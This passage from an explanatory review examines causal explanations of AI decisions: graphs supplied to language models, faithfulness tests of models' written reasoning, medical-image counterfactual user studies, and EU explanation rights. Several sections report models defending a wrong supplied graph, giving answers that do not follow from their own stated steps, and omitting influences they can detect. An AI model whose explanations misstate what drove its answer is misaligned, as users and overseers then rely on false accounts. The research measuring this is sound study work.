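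*Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of systems with several cooperating language models, also points out that asking about every pair of variables becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The number of pairs rises from 45 for ten variables to 4,950 for 100.

### Giving the language model a graph

A company can instead draw the graph itself, as users do in *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (2025). The graph is meant to stop a language-model agent from relying on correlations that may disappear, such as a feature that accompanied fraud in past records but is unrelated to fraud in a new market.

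In *Causally Grounded LLM Attribution Agents for High-Dynamic Logistics Systems*, Li (2026) tested a supplied causal graph on a synthetic benchmark of delivery problems with causes such as demand surges and driver shortages. The graph limits which causes the system may consider, a numerical component estimates their contributions, and a language model writes the explanation. The component that followed the graph had an average F1 score of 0.753 across the types of cause and outperformed a standard machine learning method without a graph. Removing a single arrow from the graph significantly reduced the component's accuracy.

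Li also found that full causal grounding raised language models' accuracy in naming the cause by 20 to 35 percentage points, with larger gains for smaller models. Some of this gain may come from the numerical component working out the answer and passing it to the language model. That would still be useful to a business, but it would be evidence of the numerical component's ability, not of the language model's reasoning. A synthetic benchmark also has a known correct graph, which a real delivery company would have to find.

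A language model may also defend a wrong graph, which Igarashi and Ichikawa call structural sycophancy in *因果推論におけるLLMの構造的迎合の定量化とプロンプトによる抑制* (a Japanese paper on measuring and reducing this behaviour). They measure how much better a model's claims agree with the supplied graph than with the true one. Telling models to verify the graph reduced this difference, but the models also made fewer claims on average. A retailer that uses the language model to criticise its graph must therefore decide how many useful suggestions it is willing to lose.

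### Does the answer follow from the written reasoning?

Many systems have no causal engine. The language model fills in a checklist or writes some other intermediate structure, then makes a decision. A teacher or doctor who corrects an item on the checklist would expect the decision to change accordingly. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, or in causal terms, whether the checklist mediates the input's effect on the decision.

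They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the intermediate structure, so every edit has one correct result.

| Task | Intermediate structure | Edit | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist of points the student made | Change an item between true and false | 1,233 |
| Checking factual claims | Yes-or-no answers to supporting questions | Change an answer | 178 |
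| Checking statements about tables | A formal query to run on the table | Change a column or an operator | 1,252 |
| Predicting what a program returns | Values of the variables at each step | Change one value | 788 |

In one example, a student explains why each electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom than the last. The grade should equal the number of true items on an eight-item checklist. The model Qwen3-8B marks seven items true and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change one of those seven items to false, leave the student's answer as it was, and ask the model to continue from the edited checklist. It gives a grade of 6, which is correct for the edited checklist.

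If the model's original structure is wrong, the researchers replace it with the correct one. For another student, the same model gave a grade of 6, although its checklist had only four true items. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, which has two true items, the model changed the grade to 2. The paper presents this as a success, but the original grade did not follow from the model's own checklist.

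Somov and colleagues therefore use two measures. The first is how often the model's original decision follows from the structure it wrote. The second is stricter and counts a case only if the decision also follows from the structure after the edit. For fact-checking, they report an average of about 0.72 on the first measure and 0.49 on the second. These figures match their detailed results only if the largest model is left out. The following averages, calculated from those results, include all 12 models.

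| Task | Original decision follows | Decision after the edit follows | Both follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Programs | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The last column can never be higher than either of the others, so some drop is almost inevitable. The cases where the original decision followed from the structure are more informative. The model did not follow the edit in about a quarter of those cases for tables, 28% for grading, 35% for fact-checking and half for programs. A person who saw only the original checklists and decisions would have had no sign of this.

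The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This makes editing less useful to a doctor who wants to correct a model's mistake.

### Reasons for ignoring an edit

For programs, larger Qwen models were worse at following edits. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, gave an original answer that followed from its own steps 74% of the time, but it did this and also followed the edit only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models work out the answer directly from the program.

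A program might add 1 to its input and double the result. With an input of 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the program returns 8. If the researchers change the intermediate value to 7, the expected answer is 14. A model that still answers 8 has ignored the edit, though 8 is the program's correct output for 3. The standard prompt did not say that anyone might alter the steps, so ignoring an obviously wrong value is not unreasonable. But the written steps did not produce the model's answer, and a user who treats them as the explanation would be mistaken.

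In fact-checking, too, a model can often take a shortcut and judge a claim without the checklist. The checklist was supposed to make the decision easier to inspect, but it also made the models less accurate. The 11 models tested both ways were right 82% of the time when they only gave a verdict and about 61% of the time when they had to fill in the checklist first.

Some failures may come from the scoring rather than the model's reasoning. The largest Qwen model's fact-checking accuracy was 40% with the standard prompt and almost 0% with stronger instructions to follow the checklist. Guessing at random between two verdicts would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests that the scoring program could not read many of the answers.

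The tests also used older open models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, and Qwen's built-in reasoning was switched off. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) ran a related test on 12 open models trained to reason at length before answering. It inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and found that accuracy was a poor indicator of faithfulness and that 49.7% of the results were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning, explanation and answer did not support the same conclusion.

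Han and colleagues count a model as faithful only if the inserted argument changes the conclusion of either its reasoning or its answer. A model that spots the flaw in the argument and returns to its original conclusion would therefore count as unfaithful, although most users would want it to do this. Such cases probably account for a minority of the 49.7%, since most failures were inconsistencies.

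### Letting a program apply the rule

Somov and colleagues then had an external tool apply the fixed rule. In the grading task, the model fills in the checklist and passes it to the tool as a list of true and false values. The tool counts the true items, and its result is the final grade.

They tested this with eight models. In most combinations of model and task, the gap between the two measures fell below 3 percentage points. For fact-checking, it fell from as much as 63 points to 3 or less. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the starting gaps do not match the paper's main results. Two models that start at 63 and 62 points in this test have gaps of 41 and 17 points in the main results. Some small models still had trouble passing the checklist correctly, and Gemma-2 2B had a gap of 26 points on grading even with the tool.

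The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule. For programs, however, they conclude that the models had been bypassing the written steps. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from using the original input to reach the decision. A further test could hide the student's answer or the program and ask the model to apply the rule to the edited structure alone. If the model succeeds, difficulty with the rule cannot be the main problem.

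The tool had a cost that the paper's main discussion barely mentions.

| Task | Accuracy when the model decides | Accuracy when the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 59% | 50% |
| Tables | 49% | 28% |
| Programs | 40% | 30% |

A mistake in the checklist leads directly to a wrong decision when the model uses the tool, but without the tool the model can still get the right answer from the input. Badly formatted requests to the tool may also have lowered the scores. The tool makes the decision correct and traceable when the checklist is good, and when it is bad, a person can at least find the mistake and know that correcting it will change the result.

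This is the best evidence here for the commercial claim, although the tool applied a known rule and did not estimate causes. It supports giving the calculation to a separate program, but it does not show why the language model marked an item true. Similarly, the engine in the fan example could not show why the language model included the season in its graph.

### Instructions and further training

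A simpler remedy is to tell the model to follow the structure. Somov and colleagues tried one prompt with a warning that someone might have altered the structure and an instruction to give it priority, and a stronger prompt that called it "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The stronger prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on the stricter measure from 0.52 to 0.63 for grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for fact-checking. Llama-3.1 8B's score fell for grading and rose for fact-checking.

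Some larger models benefited more. Qwen3-32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 on fact-checking, a substantial gain. But a company could not have predicted the prompt's effect on one model or task from its effect on another.

They also tried preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. The preferred answer followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original decision. The table gives scores on the stricter measure.

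| Task | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1 8B before | Llama-3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Tables | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Programs | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Only Qwen's improvement in grading is large. Llama's result for programs varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so its gain may be partly luck. On fact-checking, Qwen's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its original verdicts followed from its checklists more often, but it followed edits no better. Without testing the edits, this would have looked like a clear improvement in faithfulness.

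### Explanations that help to predict a model

A language model can also explain its own answer in ordinary words, but the explanation may be plausible without being faithful. In earlier research, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that models were bad at identifying the smallest change to an input that would reverse their own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a less demanding test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and found more encouraging results.

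They gave a language model a case, such as a description of a patient, and recorded its answer and explanation. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. If the explanation truthfully says that the patient's age was important, it should help to predict what happens when the age is different. The cases came from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and differed from each other in at most two features. The researchers measured

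gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 75% to 83% achieves 8 of the 25 possible percentage points, a gain of 32%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the five models that were making predictions, with average gains between 11% and 37%. By subject, the gains ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation misled all five predicting models. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

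A plausible explanation could help prediction even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped prediction more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
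|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, which seems reasonable because the difference appears in every family. But another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. An outsider who sees the case and the answer can therefore supply most of what makes these explanations useful, perhaps because the models weigh evidence in similar ways.

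### Training a model to name what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to improve explanations directly. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation should leave the word out.

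During training, the model receives a reward when it mentions an influential insertion or omits one that had no influence. The researchers then measure the correlation between influence and mention across many questions. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, has a correlation of zero.

In Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. If half the insertions are influential and the two kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that influence and mention agree in about 83% of cases. Training on random words transferred to phrases that state the user's opinion only in Llama, and only weakly. Training on those phrases did not transfer to random words in either model.

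Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about equally well, with correlations above 0.66, but still did not mention the influential words in their explanations. A model can therefore detect an influence without reporting it in its explanation.

The reward depends on both the answer and the explanation, so training could improve the score by changing either. A model might learn to report that "secretly" influenced its answer, or learn to ignore the word. Either change would make the explanation more accurate, but ignoring the word also changes the decision being explained. Naming the word also doesn't explain how it affected the answer.

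### Which parts become explainable

In the fan example, a person can inspect some parts of the system exactly and can only test others by their behaviour.

| Part of the system | What a person can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the causal engine | Which cause, outcome and settings the language model chose | Why it read the question that way |
| Proposed graph | Which influences the answer assumes | Whether each arrow is true, and whether it came from memory or evidence |
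| Causal engine | How the estimate follows from the graph and the data | Whether the estimate is true of the world |
| Fixed rule applied by a tool | How the decision follows from the checklist | Why the language model filled in the checklist as it did |
| Final report | Whether its figures and direction match the engine's result | What led the language model to add any further reasons |
| Language model's explanation of itself | How well it predicts other answers, or names tested influences | The internal process behind a particular answer |

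A separate causal model can therefore explain the estimate of 20 lost sales in terms of fans, prices and seasons, under an assumed graph, but it does not explain the language model. A graph of the language model's own inferences would describe something different, and the retailer does not need one to decide on a price.

The retailer needs the engine's result to reach the executive unchanged. The system could print the graph, the request and the estimate directly from the engine, beside the language model's summary. If the summary claimed that customers think expensive fans are better made, the executive could see that the graph had no variable for perceived quality and that the engine had never tested the claim.

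## Do causal explanations help people judge or contest a decision?

The executive in the fan example can check the language model's summary against the engine's own figures, but patients and refused customers rarely have anything to check an explanation against. People may also need an explanation for different tasks, such as understanding what information a model uses or predicting its decision in a similar case. A doctor may need to find the model's errors, and a refused applicant may need to know what to do next. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another, so it needs to be tested separately for each.

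| Outcome | A direct test |
|---|---|
| Understanding the model | The person describes what the model uses, and researchers check this against what changes its output |
| Predicting its behaviour | The person predicts its output for new cases without seeing explanations of those cases |
| Finding its errors | The person tells right outputs from wrong ones, or spots a cue the model should not use |
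| Acting after a refusal | The person follows the advice, and the next decision is different |

Ratings of satisfaction and trust are easier to collect, but they don't measure whether an explanation helps people judge or contest a decision. A refused applicant may be satisfied with a letter that gives a plausible but false reason. Trust is useful only if people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a single rating at the end of an experiment cannot show whether they do. The definition of "causability" that Chou and colleagues take from earlier research requires satisfaction as well as causal understanding, so a study that uses it should report the two separately.

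### Chest X-rays and lay participants

Mertes and colleagues (2022) report one of the more detailed user studies in *GANterfactual*. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and an adversarial network to redraw each X-ray so that the classifier's decision would change. They compared these counterfactuals with two methods that highlight important parts of an image: LIME, which marks whole patches, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produces a finer heatmap.

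The researchers recruited 122 people online and analysed the results of 118, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw one type of explanation. For 12 X-rays, they gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's, using a slider that gradually changed the original image into the counterfactual or the highlighted version. After each prediction, they were shown the classifier's diagnosis. At the end, they described what they thought its diagnoses were based on.

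The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals over each alternative in standard deviations.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the classifier's decision | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Correct description of what it uses | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | No significant difference |

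The effect in the first row is very large. If scores are normally distributed, a random person from the counterfactual group would outscore a random person from the LRP group about 85% of the time.

However, the counterfactual reveals much of the answer because it is meant to reverse the classifier's decision. If the slider turns a clear lung cloudy, the classifier must have called the original healthy. The reversal worked for about 95% of test images, so a participant who understood this could predict most decisions from the direction of the change, without knowing how the classifier would treat a new X-ray. The highlighted images showed where to look but not what the classifier had decided. A fairer test would have removed the explanations and asked for predictions on new X-rays.

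The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding. Participants scored points for naming cloudiness in the lungs, or its absence, as the key factor, and those who saw counterfactuals did so more often. People in the other groups often mentioned the abdomen, spine or heart. But the researchers chose cloudiness as the right answer because it defined the classes in the training data, and they did not establish that the classifier used only cloudiness. Chou and colleagues mention X-ray models that had learned to detect a metal token placed by technicians, and a participant who correctly noticed such a cue would have scored nothing for it.

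The trust ratings are even harder to interpret. The classifier's accuracy on the full test set was 91.7%, but the researchers deliberately chose six X-rays it had diagnosed correctly and six it had misdiagnosed. Someone who trusted it completely would therefore have been wrong about half of the 12 patients. Participants learned the classifier's decisions, but the paper does not describe telling them the correct diagnoses, so they had little basis for judging how much to trust it.

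Mertes and colleagues reported that people who saw LIME explanations trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, despite understanding it less well, and suggested that this trust might be unjustified. But the evidence that trust was similar is weak. They give a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold for a significant difference, and a test statistic of −0.29, which is far too close to zero for that p-value and may be a misprint.

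The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether LIME and LRP helped or hindered people. It also did not use a causal graph. Mertes and colleagues warn that the strong edits that helped lay participants may look exaggerated to experts, and that the advantage may be smaller when a decision depends on an object's location rather than its texture.

### Dermatologists as auditors

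In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), experts used generated images to find out what five skin cancer classifiers relied on. Two of the classifiers came from phone apps already available to the public. The preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the procedure in full.

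For each skin image, a generator produced two versions of the same lesion, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw, at first in their own words and later with help from a list built from those answers. The audit covered 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, which made 960 pairs across five classifiers. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, each dermatologist needed about 24 hours.

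The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Doctors associate darker pigment with melanoma, and so did the classifiers, except for one on a type of image it had not been trained on. But the audit also found cues that should probably not affect a diagnosis, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A pinker image made one classifier more likely to predict a benign lesion and another more likely to predict a malignant one.

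The researchers checked this last finding without a generator, using a program to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection. The classifiers' outputs moved in the directions the audit had suggested, and the largest average change was a fall of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence about the classifiers because the program changed only the colour. No comparable program could add or remove most of the other features, so the evidence for those depends more heavily on the generator.

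Agreement with doctors is a poor substitute for accuracy. The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma, one of the phone apps, about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma better.

Darker surrounding skin also pushed predictions towards cancer, but DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because the generator may change both together. A causal model of how photographs are produced would help by separating the patient's skin tone from the lighting and camera settings, though it would still require images in which these vary independently.

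The audit found possible errors but did not test whether explanations help doctors. No comparison group of dermatologists worked with highlighted images or without explanations, and nobody measured whether the two doctors became better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) comes closer to testing this. Two radiologists viewed 240 predictions, each explained once by a counterfactual and once by traditional methods, and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. The important measure is the gap between their confidence in correct predictions and their confidence in false alarms, because if counterfactuals raise both equally, the radiologists are no better at finding errors.

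### The missing test of a causal graph

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated what a causal graph adds to an explanation for human users. Recent work on medical counterfactuals mostly compares images. In September 2026, for instance, Kelly and colleagues compared their method with GANterfactual by measuring label changes and distances from the original image. Also in 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation of one case helps to predict another, but language models made the predictions.

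It would not be hard to test whether causal explanations help. Researchers could simulate loan applicants whose income and savings follow known equations, and show every participant the same bank refusing the same applicant. One group would see only the decision, a second would also see a counterfactual that changes income alone, and a third would see the counterfactual with a graph showing that savings follow income. Participants would then predict new decisions with the explanations hidden, look for cases the bank had decided wrongly, and choose what an applicant should do. The simulator would show whether that choice led to a loan. A fourth group could receive a wrong graph, to test whether people notice the error or find the graph convincing.

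A test of adding a graph to an otherwise identical explanation would need more people than the X-ray study, which planned for 37 in each group. With 37 per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. The graph might well have a smaller effect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 people per group.

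### Advice after a refusal

Advice to a refused applicant assumes both that the decision rule works as described and that a particular action will change the applicant's record as expected. The earlier loan example showed how advice goes wrong when it ignores the effect of income on savings. An action can also have side effects that work against the applicant.

Suppose a telephone company requires a score of 55 and calculates it as

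score = 50 + 10 (if the customer lives in a favoured district) − 15 (if the customer has moved in the past year)

A customer who lives elsewhere and hasn't moved recently scores 50, so the company refuses them. Changing the district on the form raises the score to 60, so "you would have been accepted at an address in that district" accurately describes the rule. But if the customer actually moves there, the score falls to 45 and stays below the threshold for a year.

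To give good advice, the company needs to know that moving house also creates a recent move. That knowledge would not help the customer if the explanation misdescribed the rule. If the company actually based its decision on unpaid bills, even a perfect model of the effects of moving would lead the customer to move for no benefit.

The customer can contest the decision with just a faithful account of the data and the rule. If the record has the wrong address, or if the law forbids the company to use the district, the customer can object without knowing what would happen after a move.

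Researchers who design advice for applicants often oversimplify the causal relationships involved. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues ask that a counterfactual be faithful to the model, similar to real successful applicants ("plausible") and possible for the person to carry out. They train the classifier so that its counterfactuals have these properties, rather than searching for better explanations of a finished classifier. This also makes the classifier rely less on features that people can't change, such as age. They report that implausibility fell by up to 90%, and that when such features were protected from change, the size of the change needed to reach a favourable decision fell by 19% on average.

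This can help applicants by changing the rule itself. But the method sets limits on each feature separately, which Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification because, for example, older people may have completed more education. The method could rule out advice to become younger, but it would not account for the fact that an applicant who moves house will then have moved recently.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

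European law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 on what that right includes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Yet her credit score was good, according to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

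Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing its decision declined to demand more. CK went back to court, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to provide.

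Their answer, in paragraph 66 of the judgment as quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz notizen, is that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment*, sets out the main consequences:

- The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
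- Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.
- If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule.

The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, but it must also be intelligible. An explanation could therefore fail if it is a complete formula that the customer can't follow or a clear letter that is false.

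The court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual about the company's procedure. Dun & Bradstreet could answer it by changing an entry and recalculating the score, much as Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The ruling does not explicitly require a causal model of CK's life or advice on how to get a contract. In the example of the favoured district, telling someone that "another address would have raised your score to 60" would follow the court's suggestion but still be bad advice.

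### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) adds a second right, which lets people ask the organisation using an AI system (the deployer) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

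The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions made solely by automated means. A request for an explanation under Article 86 also goes to a different organisation, the deployer. In a case like CK's, that would probably be the mobile operator, which may not know how the credit agency calculated the score. A patient with a chest X-ray would usually have no claim under Article 86, because diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

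Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its start date is now less clear. On 24 July the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which the law firm CMS (2026) says is known as the AI Omnibus. It postpones the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the Parliament and Council chose fixed dates over the Commission's more flexible timetable.

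Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* described the proposed delay as applying to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the final text keeps that wording, the right it grants has applied since 2 August 2026.

Even then, the right may be hard to use before December 2027. The provisions that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so a company could argue that none of its systems is high-risk yet. The related duty to inform people, in Article 26(11), has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert, so some people may not know there is anything to ask about. Anyone who wants to rely on the right before then should check the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates.

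### Could these methods supply the explanations?

"The role of the AI system" in Article 86 is partly a causal question, although the article does not mention a causal graph either. Suppose a bank's staff refuse applicants who score below 40, accept those who score above 60 and read the full file of everyone in between. The score settles the decision for an applicant who scores 35, but only sends the file of one who scores 50 to an employee, whose reasons then matter most. A counterfactual for the scoring model would show how either applicant could have scored higher, but not what the employee would have done. To show that, the bank would need its written procedure and records of past decisions, or an experiment in which staff decide some cases without seeing the score.

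Existing methods can supply much of what the law requires companies to explain about the scoring model itself. A company can list the data it used, rerun the model with one entry changed and report the result. A language model could write the letter, if the company checks the text against those results. But one such counterfactual would seldom be enough, because it may leave out most of the data the model used.

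It is harder for CK to check what she receives. The Austrian court's expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If two people with the same relevant data had different scores, the company's account of the rule would be wrong or incomplete. If the list contains other customers' data, the authority or court may have to compare the entries for her.
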